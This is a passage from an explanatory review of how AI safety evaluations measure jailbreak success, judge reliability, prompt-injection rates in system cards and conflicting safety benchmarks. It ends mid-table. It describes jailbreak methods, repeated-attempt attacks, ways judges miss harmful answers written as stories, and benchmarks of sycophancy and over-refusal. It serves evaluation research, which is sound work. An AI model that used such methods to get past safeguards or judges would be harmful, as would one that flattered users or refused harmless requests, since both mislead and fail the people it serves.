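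A judge's errors can change with the style of an answer. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports or stories. New human labels matched the original ones in at least 99% of cases. The HarmBench classifier missed 12% of the harmful answers in their original form and 36% when rewritten as stories. Its implied attack success rate fell from 55% to 39%, although the answers were as harmful as before. The results of LLaMA Guard, another classifier, hardly changed. Some judges might therefore underrate attacks that ask for a story, such as DeepInception. This is one possible reason why DeepInception scored zero under the classifier in the study by Nguyen and colleagues. Eiras and colleagues also found, as did Gao, that adding harmless text around a harmful answer can make some judges label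 it harmless.

Mu's results are more favourable to automatic judges. Mu compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. Five of the six need a general language model, and Mu used the same model for all five so that differences between them would come from the method.

- JADES breaks the request into weighted sub-questions and scores how well the answer covers each. It came first on both sets, with accuracies of 92.3% and 95.2%.
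- StrongREJECT came second, with 89.5% and 93.0%.
- The HarmBench classifier followed, with 88.3% on the first set.
- The judge from JailbreakBench, another jailbreak benchmark, gives a single overall verdict. It had the lowest combined score for precision and TPR on the first set, and 85.5% accuracy on the second.

One of the two sets comes from JADES and the other from JailMeter, a sixth judge. JADES also did best on the JailMeter set, so its lead is probably not just a result of being tested on its own set.

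A judge can get the overall rate of harmful answers nearly right while misclassifying many individual answers, as the JailbreakBench judge did. On the second set, people considered 73 of 330 answers harmful (22%), and the published figures imply that the judge flagged 85 (26%). Of those 85, 30 were false alarms, and the judge missed 18 harmful answers. The two kinds of error nearly cancelled out in this set but might not for another model.

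Schwinn and colleagues reached a much harsher conclusion, that judges of adversarial answers do only slightly better than chance. They attacked four open models with 100 HarmBench requests and had people label 6,642 answers. (One passage in the paper says 6,442, but the two rounds of labelling, 2,370 and 4,272, add up to 6,642. The paper also swaps the percentages of harmful and harmless answers; the 1,437 that people found harmful are 22% of the total, not 78%.) From these they made a set of 2,746 answers, half harmful and half harmless. On answers to unmodified requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% for Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for Gemma-27B.

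A StrongREJECT classifier had already flagged all the labelled answers as harmful. Schwinn and colleagues left out the rest because most were plain refusals and labelling them would have used up the budget. The coin-flip result therefore applies only to flagged answers, and the study does not measure how much harm the classifier missed.

This selection helps explain how judges can score 90% in one study and 50% in another. If 900 of 1,000 answers are plain refusals, a judge that recognises every refusal and labels the other 100 at random is right about 95% of the time, but the attack success rate it produces depends entirely on the random labels. High overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a judge can compare attacks. Selection does not explain the whole difference, since Mu's second set contained no refusals and several judges still did well on it.

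Errors among flagged answers can change which attack looks best. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, an attack called Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after each rate was multiplied by the judge's precision (the share of flagged answers that were actually harmful). Best-of-N tries many slightly altered versions of a request, which gives the judge many chances to flag a harmless answer by mistake.

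### Error or difference of definition

Two judges may disagree because one is wrong or because they apply different definitions. The keyword rule is clearly wrong to count the translated requests if the claim is that an attack obtains harmful help, because the answers contain none. Its count could be right if the claim is that the model failed to refuse. The judges also made errors on the stories in the study by Eiras and colleagues, since their verdicts changed while the human labels stayed the same.

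A developer checking whether a model's training makes it refuse should count flawed bomb instructions as a failure, but someone estimating how much help a criminal would get may reasonably not. Nguyen and colleagues add that harassment can do harm simply by being written, whereas answers to other requests are dangerous only if they are correct and usable.

Even with a fixed definition of harm, the same judge can reach different verdicts depending on how its instructions are written. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored six models' answers to all 400 HarmBench requests under 12 differently worded sets of instructions. All 12 defined harm as specific information that someone could act on. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful still ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 points. Up to 20.1 of those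 points came from rewording instructions without changing their structure or the kind of role they gave the judge.

The ranking was much steadier. Kendall's tau between the rankings averaged 0.89, which for six models is roughly equivalent to two adjacent models trading places. DeepSeek V3 ranked as the least safe under all 12 wordings. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which have similar rates, often switched positions.

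Passing or failing a fixed threshold would depend on the wording far more than the ranking does. If a model had to stay under 5%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would pass with one wording, at 4.8%, and fail with the other 11, at up to 21.9%. Even GPT-4.1, whose rate moved by only 2.1 points, would pass with some wordings and fail with others, with rates between 3.2% and 5.2%.

Most of the variation comes from copyright. The harmful share in that category varied by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 in any other. Copyright requests make up a quarter of the benchmark, so they alone could move the overall rate by about ten points. Zhang suggests that people could also disagree about many of these answers, such as when a model paraphrases a protected text. The variation therefore seems to come more from an unclear definition than from a judge's inability to recognise harm. However, Zhang had no human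 labels, so we can't tell from the study which wording is the most accurate.

Writing a better definition may not be enough either. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 judges definitions of safety that differed from the ones they seemed to apply by default, and the judges rarely changed their evaluations. An evaluator with an unusual definition therefore has to check that the judge follows it.

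### Making the rates more reliable

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each combination of model and attack being compared. This addresses the problem most directly, but every combination needs human labels, and a few dozen labels leave wide margins of error. Zhang suggests reporting the range of rates over several wordings, which takes less work, but a narrow range does not prove that the judge is right because all the wordings could share the same error.

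Adding more judges has the same weakness. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which nearly all their judges agreed with one another and disagreed with people. They propose restricting tests to the 41 requests whose answers judges score most accurately, which raised the judges' average accuracy from under 60% to 70%. Part of this gain may be chance, since they chose the requests and measured the gain on the same answers. The restriction also changes what the test measures, because a model's weaknesses may lie in the subjects that are hard to judge.

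Davis and colleagues changed the judge's task instead. Three language models judging with the same instructions gave a variant of GCG success rates from 6% to 88%. In their method, a language model sees only the answer and writes the request it would fulfil. Another call to the model invents five similar requests as decoys. The model then compares the reconstructed request with each decoy and picks the one that matches the original request, or neither. The attack succeeds if the reconstruction wins most of the comparisons. If the answer only translates the request, the reconstruction should be empty, because the model is told to ignore anything the answer merely repeats.

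This method reduced the spread between the three judging models from 82 points to 12 and gave the lowest average error on two human-labelled benchmarks. It misses harmful answers that are too incomplete to reveal the request, so it tends to underestimate the true rate. This makes it less suitable for certifying that a model is safe than for showing that an attack works.

Some comparisons need no exact rate. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, put the same requests to eight open models with and without jailbreaks, and used the same group of judges for both. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. If the judges' error rates are equal in both conditions, subtracting one rate from the other gives

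$$\text{ASR}_2 - \text{ASR}_1 = (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}) \times (\alpha_2 - \alpha_1)$$

The difference then has the right sign as long as TPR is higher than FPR, but it is too small unless the judges are perfect. For example, if TPR minus FPR is 0.6, the reported increase of 7.57 points would correspond to a true increase of 12.6 points.

The assumption of equal error rates is doubtful when a jailbreak changes the style of the answers. Three of the eight models appeared safer under attack than without it. The possible causes Maple and colleagues list include judge behaviour, real robustness, and the models' failure to understand the altered request.

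## Jailbreak tests: one attempt or many

Even if the judge never makes a mistake, an attack success rate depends on how many responses are sampled for each request. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may comply the next time. A test with one response per request and a test with a hundred can therefore lead to different verdicts on the same model.

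### One-shot and any-of-K rates

The one-shot rate is the share of requests that succeed when each gets a single response. The any-of-K rate is the share for which at least one of K responses succeeds. (Tests of AI agents sometimes use the opposite rule and require success on every trial.)

Suppose request $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$ on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the next. All K attempts then fail with probability $(1-p_i)^K$, and at least one succeeds with probability $1-(1-p_i)^K$. For $n$ requests, the expected rates are

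$$\text{one-shot} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \qquad\qquad \text{any-of-}K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^K\right]$$

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts and a 98% chance in 400.

Attempts are not always independent. If the model always picks the most probable next word, the same prompt produces the same response every time, so repeating it adds nothing. An attacker who learns from each refusal and rewrites the request, as PAIR does, may have a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first. If a company suspends accounts after several suspicious requests, later attempts from a suspended account have no chance of success.

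Changing the number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two models. In the invented example below, every request to model A has a 2% chance of succeeding on each attempt. With model B, 10% of the requests always succeed and the rest never do.

| Attempts per request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 10% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 10% |
| 6 | 11.4% | 10% |
| 15 | 26.1% | 10% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 10% |

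Model A looks five times as safe as model B when each request is tried once, but much less safe when each is tried 100 times. B's jailbreak success rate doesn't rise with more attempts because the requests that fail the first time never succeed.

The two models differ in their average success probability, but a difference in how that probability is spread over the requests is enough to separate them. Take a model C with which 2% of requests always succeed and the rest never do. Its one-shot rate is the same as A's, but after 100 attempts it still stands at 2%, compared with 86.7% for A. If $\bar{p}$ is the one-shot rate and attempts are independent, then

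$$\bar{p} \;\le\; \text{any-of-}K \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar{p})^K$$

Model C is at the lower end of this range and model A at the upper end, where all requests are equally vulnerable. For large K, the range is too wide to infer an any-of-K rate from a one-shot rate without knowing how success varies between requests.

### The best of 392 responses against one

Chouldechova and colleagues found a comparison of this kind in a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which proposed a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation. The method keeps the request the same and varies the decoding settings, which control how randomly the model picks its words. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for GCG on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

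For each request, Generation Exploitation tried 49 settings and drew eight responses under each, 392 in all. A scoring model selected the response that looked most harmful, and the judge assessed that one. GCG searched for 500 steps, after which the judge assessed a single response to the final prompt. The 0.89 is therefore close to an any-of-392 rate, while the 0.31 is a one-shot rate. (Chouldechova and colleagues checked the effect of the scoring model in their own runs. Letting the judge see every response instead raised the rate only modestly.)

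If a request has a 1% chance of success per response, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 responses. If all requests were equally vulnerable, a chance of less than 0.6% per response would produce the 0.89 success rate. This doesn't prove that GCG is the stronger attack, because the two numbers measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison, in which GCG also gets 392 tries, using prompts from 392 of its 500 steps.

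They then tested whether the decoding settings matter at all. Using the same 100 harmful requests and two Llama 2 models, they drew 49 responses per request under each of 49 settings. The main setting is temperature, and a higher temperature makes the model's choices more random. The one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the any-of-49 rate rose with temperature. The one-shot result partly contradicts Huang and colleagues, who had claimed that some settings make a model more vulnerable on a single response.

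The any-of-49 rate rose because the spread of success rates across requests changed, while their mean hardly did. At higher temperatures many requests succeeded less often, but more went from practically no chance of success to a small one. For example, if one request's chance of success per attempt falls from 90% to 60% and another's rises from zero to 5%, their average drops. Over 49 attempts, however, the first is still practically certain to succeed at least once, and the second now has a 92% chance.

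### Elaborate jailbreaks and plain repetition

The same mismatch can make an elaborate jailbreak look more effective than it is. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks on 160 requests, giving each jailbreak about 50 attempts per request. Their baseline was only one response to each unaltered request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and at least one response succeeded for 83% of them. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had a reported success rate of 88% (±4 points) on this model, and most of the others were below 60%.

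The two teams used different judges, so the five-point gap between 83% and 88% means little. The 160 requests also include the harmless questions about dating apps, which raise both figures. But the result still undermines any claim that a jailbreak is powerful because it beats a single plain request. Chouldechova and colleagues want anyone who reports an any-of-K rate for a new jailbreak to show that it beats K plain repetitions of the request. They also suggest a harder baseline, the Best-of-N attack, which makes a small random change to the request each time.

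An elaborate jailbreak may still be useful if it works in fewer attempts, or at the ordinary temperature of a chat app where users cannot change it. A comparison only at K = 50 would not show either advantage.

Readers also have to check which rule a study used, because the name of the measure doesn't always make it clear. Chouldechova and colleagues found studies using "Top-1" for two different calculations. Chu and colleagues count a request as a success if any of the attempts succeeds. In the paper on a jailbreak called GPTFuzzer, "Top-1" means the success rate of the single best prompt template. If one template works on half of the requests and another works on the other half, the "Top-1" rate is 100% by the rule of Chu and colleagues and 50% by GPTFuzzer's. Even the success rate of a single template is too high if researchers pick the best of many templates on the same requests they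 use to report the result. This bias tends to grow with the number of templates they try.

### Two experiments with more and fewer attempts

Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks on the Vicuna model by changing how many attempts each got. DeepInception, the science-fiction attack, originally got one response per request, while the rewriting attack got five separate searches of up to five rounds each. In the follow-up, DeepInception got five responses and the rewriting attack got one search of up to five rounds. The same language model judged the results using the StrongREJECT instructions.

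| Attack on Vicuna | Original test | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 32% | 66% |
| Rewriting | 64% | 16% |

Rewriting went from 32 points ahead to 50 points behind. Each figure is based on 50 requests, so gaps this wide are unlikely to be due to the choice of requests, although each again comes from a single run.

With one search, rewriting had a lower response limit and also a single starting point, which matters because each revision depends on the previous ones. Nguyen and colleagues therefore do not attribute the whole swing to the number of responses. The formula gives a rough idea of how much repetition could explain. If one search succeeds 16% of the time, five independent searches would succeed up to 58% of the time, not far from the 64% in the original test. For DeepInception, five independent tries at 32% would succeed up to 85% of the time. The actual rate was 66%,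 which suggests that some requests were much harder than others.

The follow-up comparison is also unfair, even though both attacks get the same number of responses. The rewriting attack makes additional use of the model to rephrase requests and check for refusals, while DeepInception does not. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting success at several budgets so that readers can see where one attack overtakes another.

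In a separate experiment, they used no jailbreak. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running language models. With one response per request, none of the three judges counted any request as a success. With 100 responses per request, the keyword rule counted 100% of the requests as successes, the preference-trained classifier 80% and the language model 50%.

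Some responses that passed the keyword rule were incoherent text containing words from the request. Nguyen and colleagues looked through the responses and estimated that about 42% of the requests had really succeeded at least once, but they call this an informal count by subjective criteria. High any-of-K rates need particular caution because a judge's false positives accumulate over many samples.

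A success rate of zero at one attempt per request is consistent with a rate of 50% at 100 attempts. If every response had a 0.7% chance of being a successful jailbreak, about half of the requests would succeed within 100 attempts, but a test with one response for each of 50 requests would still show no successes about 70% of the time. Such a test is therefore very weak evidence that a model would resist repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that safety training often makes harmful answers unlikely but still possible. They leave this as a hypothesis, since some of the extra successes may be nonsense that the judge wrongly counted.

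### Rates in developers' system cards

Developers publish system cards, which describe the tests and risks of a new model. Some cards now give the success rates of prompt injection against AI agents for several different numbers of attempts. AI agents are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a code editor.

In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic uses a benchmark called Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI), which the security company Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks from a public competition, and the attacks were selected because they worked on several models. Anthropic also reports tests in which the attacker refines the attacks. The attacker gets 200 attempts per scenario in the tests of coding and of computer use, where the model operates a graphical interface.

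Figures for two earlier Claude models come from the press. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported Opus 4.6's results in a test with a graphical interface, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Opus 4.5's results on an older Gray Swan benchmark. The last column of the table is calculated with the formula for independent attempts, assuming all scenarios are equally vulnerable. All Claude figures from the Opus 5 card come from tests without additional safeguards.

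| Model and test | K | Success per attempt | At least one success in K | If all scenarios were equally vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 10 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 100 | 4.7% | 63.0% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | 17.8% | 78.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, IPI | 15 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, IPI | 15 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3% |
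| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI), IPI | 15 | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 200 | 0.56% | 32.5% (13 of 40) | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 7.1% (1 of 14) | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, computer use | 200 | 7.14% | 50.0% (7 of 14) | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, computer use, no thinking | 200 | 6.21% | 64.3% (9 of 14) | 100% |

"No thinking" means the model did not write out its reasoning before acting. The tests differ in their attacks and scenarios, so only rows from the same test can be used to rank models.

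In every row, the measured any-of-K rate is below the calculated one because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. For Opus 4.5, the formula's result is close to the measured rate at ten attempts but far too high at 100, because by then attacks have succeeded in all the easy scenarios and only the hard ones remain.

The two rows for Opus 5 with 200 attempts are a real example of the difference between models A and C. The success rate per attempt is almost the same for coding and computer use, but the roughly 15 successes in computer use all occurred in one scenario, while the roughly 45 in coding were spread over 13. A persistent attacker would therefore have a better chance in coding, although the 7.1% for computer use is very uncertain because it is based on only 14 scenarios.

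Whether thinking makes Opus 4.8 safer in computer use depends on the measure. Without thinking, fewer attack attempts succeeded, but more scenarios had at least one success. The difference in scenarios was only two, however, and Sonnet 5 showed the opposite pattern in Anthropic's browser test. Turning thinking off in that test slightly raised the success rate per attempt, from 0.93% to 1.01%, but lowered the number of scenarios with a success from nine to seven out of 129. These results are weak evidence about the effect of thinking, but they show that a developer could pick whichever measure suits its case.

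On IPI, the 15-attempt rates for other models ranged from 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5 to 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest rate among models from developers other than Anthropic, at 16.5%. Anthropic tested its competitors' models through their public services, which may have favoured those models by including extra safeguards. However, the attacks were fixed, not adapted to each model.

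The inequality above shows that some rankings also hold at one attempt. If attempts are independent, Luna's 43.9% within 15 attempts implies a one-shot rate of at least 3.8%. Opus 5's one-shot rate cannot exceed its 15-attempt rate of 2.0%, so Opus 5 is also safer than Luna on this benchmark at one attempt. The order of Muse Spark and Sol is less certain, because Muse Spark's 16.5% within 15 attempts is compatible with any one-shot rate from 1.2% to 16.5%, and Sol's is 3.1%.

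Comparing results from different numbers of attempts can be legitimate if the model that faced more attempts still proves more robust. Anthropic points out that one attempt on Sol succeeds more often (3.1%) than 15 attempts on Opus 5 (2.0%). Opus 5 faced the harder test, so the mismatch strengthens the conclusion that it is more robust. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, the mismatch favored the conclusion, because the extra attempts went to the attack they wanted to show was stronger.

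Few developers make such checks possible. According to VentureBeat's comparison of safety documents, OpenAI reported a single score for known prompt injections in its GPT-5.5 system card, Google published no prompt-injection test for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta reported results on AgentDojo without showing how attack success rises with the number of attempts.

Gray Swan's own tracker now applies the same rule to models from many companies. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* says these are 15 different attacks, not repeats of one. If the attempts are independent, Nemotron's rate for a single attack must be at least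 17%, which is already above Argon's rate for 15, so the ranking of these two models does not depend on the number of attacks allowed. That number might affect the order of Argon and its sister model Gemini 4 Carbon, which had a 15-attack rate of 2.5%.

### Choosing the number of attempts

The right K depends on who makes the attempts and how much harm a success would do. For an ordinary user who asks once and accepts a refusal, the one-shot rate is the relevant figure, or perhaps an any-of-3 rate if the app has a button for generating a new answer. Of the invented models, A is the better choice for such users.

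Testing against a persistent attacker requires a large K. An attacker who wants the answer to one particular request will need 50 attempts on average against model A, while model B either complies on the first attempt or never does. If the attacker chose the request without knowing B's weak spots, B is the safer model nine times out of ten. But an attacker who would be satisfied with any harmful answer can try different requests instead of repeating one. Ten random requests, each sent once, would produce at least one success 65% of the time against B and 18% of the time against A. An any-of-K rate for repeated requests does not measure this second threat.

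Testing with a very large number of attempts (K) can exaggerate the danger from one attacker. Anthropic calls its tests with 200 attempts deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually do not know the exact system they are attacking and each further attempt increases the risk of detection. How much this matters depends on the product, since someone who runs an open model on their own computer can make a million attempts without anyone noticing.

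For a company with millions of conversations, the relevant figure is the expected number of successes. If each of $N$ harmful requests gets one response, this is $N$ times the average one-shot success rate, however much the rate varies between requests. A million such requests would produce about 20,000 successes against model A and 100,000 against model B, so A is again the better choice. This count suits harms that add up, such as fraudulent emails. The chance of even one success matters more when a single answer does lasting damage, as with working instructions that anyone can copy. A request with a one-in-a-million chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a million attempts.

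Prompt injection can reach this scale without any effort by the attacker, because a single hidden instruction on a public web page may reach every agent that visits. At a success rate of 0.2%, 100,000 visits would lead to about 200 hijacked agents, if the visits resemble the test scenarios. Even a test with no successes may not rule out such numbers. In Anthropic's browser test, with its strongest safeguards switched on, none of 1,290 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 with thinking. If the true rate were one in 1,000, a test of that size would still have more than a one-in-four chance of finding no successes, and a million attempts would produce about 1,000 successes.

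## Safety benchmarks that rank the same models differently

A model that refused every request would be useless, but it would pass all the jailbreak tests described so far, regardless of which judge was used or how many attempts the attacker had. Jailbreak tests contain only harmful requests, so they cannot detect over-refusal, which means refusing harmless ones. Other safety benchmarks test for biased answers, false beliefs or flattery, and a model near the top on one of them can be near the bottom on another.

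### Over-refusal

The over-refusal benchmarks XSTest and OR-Bench contain many harmless prompts that look harmful, as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program might. Ordinary test questions hardly reveal over-refusal. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) compares jailbreak defences for diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in several steps instead of writing it word by word. With either the Self-Reminder or the RPO defence, the model refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, maths and programming questions. On XSTest, however, refusals rose from 12.2% without a defence to 20.6% with Self-Reminder and 28.3% with RPO.

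Researchers disagree about how closely safety and over-refusal are linked. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) says jailbreak defences often cause severe over-refusal because models cannot effectively distinguish harmless requests that look dangerous from malicious ones. But *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports almost no correlation across 21 models between how often a model refuses harmless requests and how often it complies with harmful ones (r = −0.032).

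Both can be true. Suppose, for example, that a model gives each request a suspicion score and refuses if the score is above a threshold. Scores for harmless requests average 0, scores for harmful ones have a higher average, and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

| Invented example | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests average 2, threshold 1 | 16% | 16% |
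| Harmful requests average 2, threshold 0 | 50% | 2% |
| Harmful requests average 4, threshold 2 | 2% | 2% |

A crude defence lowers the threshold, which moves the model from the first row to the second. The model in the third row distinguishes the two kinds of request better, so it makes fewer errors of both kinds. A comparison of 21 models mixes differences in threshold with differences in this ability, so the correlation can disappear even if every model faces a trade-off.

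Over-refusal rates in the study ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%. Airavata, which had the highest rate, still complied with 11.70% of harmful requests, so a model that refuses often is not necessarily safe. However, 21 models are too few to support the study's claim that a model's refusal rate gives essentially no information about its vulnerability. With that sample, a correlation near zero has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.46 to 0.41, which includes moderate correlations in either direction.

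### Four definitions of safe behaviour

In a February post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) described a study of six models on four safety benchmarks. Gringras preregistered the main hypotheses and analysis, publishing them before collecting the data. An October 2026 revision, with 60,112 scored responses, corrects several results. The figures below come from the revision unless otherwise noted.

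The models are Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2, in the versions available in February 2026. The first three benchmarks in the table are multiple-choice tests. A language model judged the answers to the fourth.

| Benchmark | Items | What counts as safe | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (bias) | 800 | Answering "unknown" if the text leaves open which person a question refers to, and naming the right person if it does not | 90.8% |
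| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 817 | Choosing the true answer over common misconceptions | 83.5% |
| Sycophancy | 500 | Choosing an opinion other than the one the user is pressing for | 33.8% |
| XSTest and OR-Bench (refusal calibration) | 500 | Answering 375 harmless requests and refusing 125 harmful ones | 74.5% |

Each definition rewards different behaviour, some of it undesirable. A model that contradicted every user would score a perfect 100% on sycophancy, and a model that always answered "unknown" would get about half of the BBQ items right. On refusal calibration, refusing everything scores 25%, while refusing nothing scores 75%, slightly above the six models' average.

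The next table compares the five models that have valid results on all four benchmarks. The last two columns are calculated from published totals and may be off by about a point.

| Model | Sycophancy | Bias and truthfulness together | Refusal calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 95% | 88% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 88% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 83% | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 84% | 78% |
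| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 80% | 82% |

Opus leads in every column, but the order of the other four models on refusal calibration is the reverse of their order on sycophancy. Kendall's tau between these two rankings is −0.2 over all five models. It is 0.8 between sycophancy and the middle column, so those two benchmarks mostly agree.

GPT-5.2 comes last on refusal calibration because it refused 57.1% of the harmless requests. A buyer worried about flattery would still prefer it to Llama 4, but one whose customers ask about medicines or household poisons might prefer Llama 4. A general readiness to go along with the user may help a model on refusal calibration and hurt it on flattery, but the study does not test this.

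### The same questions without answer options

Gringras also asked five of the models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended formats. The general-knowledge test MMLU and a set of factual questions about AI served as controls, since neither measures safety.

| Test | Questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
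| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Models score higher on MMLU when they are given options, probably because they can recognise a right answer that they would not have produced. Their safety scores are worse with options. One plausible reason is that a model answering freely can say that a question has no clear answer, but must pick one when given a list of opinions.

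The format also changed which model came first on the 70 sycophancy questions in this comparison. GPT-5.2 led Opus 4.6 by 57.1% to 42.1% in multiple choice, but Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0% when the models answered freely. GPT-5.2's multiple-choice lead depended on this set of questions, since Opus led by 49.0% to 42.5% on all 500 multiple-choice questions.

The two formats were also scored differently, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the models' behaviour. A program read the chosen letter in multiple choice, while a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the open answers. If that judge were equally lenient on every benchmark, the control scores should have risen too, and they did not. But the judge had separate instructions for each benchmark, so it could have been lenient on sycophancy and strict on MMLU. The control with facts about AI has only ten questions, too few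 to rule this out. To check the judge's scores, people would have to score a sample of the open answers without knowing which model wrote them.

### A scaffold that removed the answer options

The models in most AI products do not work alone. A scaffold is the software around a model that splits up tasks, calls tools or reviews answers. Gringras compared direct use of each model with three scaffolds:

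- ReAct lets the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools, such as a calculator, for up to five rounds.
- The multi-agent scaffold has a second copy of the model criticise the answer, after which the first may revise it once.
- Map-reduce splits the question into smaller ones, answers those separately and combines the results.

The table shows how many points each scaffold added to or took from the average safety score, counting only items with a valid response both with and without the scaffold.

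| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

Map-reduce makes models look much less safe on TruthfulQA but safer on XSTest and OR-Bench. Much of the improvement on XSTest and OR-Bench comes from fewer refusals of harmless requests, known as over-refusal. With map-reduce, GPT-5.2's over-refusal fell from 57.1% to 37.1%, but Llama 4's refusal of harmful requests also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%. Because harmless requests make up three quarters of this benchmark, a 20-point fall in over-refusal adds 15 points to the score, while an 11-point fall in refusals of harmful requests subtracts less than three.

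At least part of the large losses on BBQ and TruthfulQA has a less alarming explanation. For example, an invented question might ask what happens to swallowed chewing gum and offer four possible answers.

1. The model splits the question into smaller ones, such as "How does the body digest gum?"
2. Separate calls to the model, known as workers, each answer one of these. They see neither the original question nor its four options.
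3. A last call receives the original question, the options and the workers' answers, and picks an option.

Gringras traced the inputs and found that at most 4% of those that reached the workers contained the answer options. Without these options, the workers could not compare the true answer with the misconceptions or see that "unknown" was available. On BBQ items where "unknown" was correct, DeepSeek's share of biased choices rose from 2.7% to 28.9%.

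In a small check with DeepSeek and 50 BBQ questions, Gringras's map-reduce scaffold lowered the score by 28 points. A version built with LangChain, a popular toolkit for scaffolds, lowered it by only four points on the same questions. The workers in the LangChain version also saw the original question. This supports the explanation, although the two versions may differ in other ways. According to the February post, passing the options on to the workers recovered 40% to 89% of the loss, depending on the model.

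The post concluded that the finding about scaffolds was really about format, partly because map-reduce made no difference within either format. The revision is more cautious. Every call in the format comparison received the full question with any options it had, so the experiment could not test what happens when workers don't receive the options. Map-reduce also remains a problem for anyone whose product uses it, because the final answers were worse whatever the cause.

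The wording of the instructions within a scaffold also affects scores. Gringras compared four-call chains that differed only in that wording. Strong instructions to look for bias lowered the BBQ score of all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. Most of the loss came from questions whose text identified the right person. On these, the models answered "unknown" 9.4% of the time when used directly and 31.6% of the time with the strong instructions. Strong instructions to look for misconceptions raised all six models' scores on TruthfulQA, by up to 18.7 points. A model told to review answers with suspicion overturns correct answers as well as wrong ones, so the effect on the score depends on how many answers were right to begin with.

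### Two models that moved in opposite directions

Map-reduce changed the average sycophancy score by less than half a point, but the average concealed much larger changes in individual models. Opus fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, and Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. The order of the five models also changed, with GPT-5.2 taking first place and Opus dropping to third. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.4.

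The sycophancy questions describe a user, including details such as political leaning, and in the map-reduce scaffold the model sometimes copied these details into the smaller questions. Opus did so for half of the items and resisted flattery on 18.7% of them, compared with 46.0% of the rest. Llama 4 did so for about a quarter of the items, with a similar gap. Gringras found this pattern after the fact, and the copying may not have caused the gap, because the models may have mentioned the user's politics on the items where they would have agreed with the user anyway.

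### Whether one safety score would do

Gringras scored each response 1 if it was safe and 0 if not, then calculated how much of the variation in scores the benchmark, model and scaffold each explain.

| Source of variation | Share |
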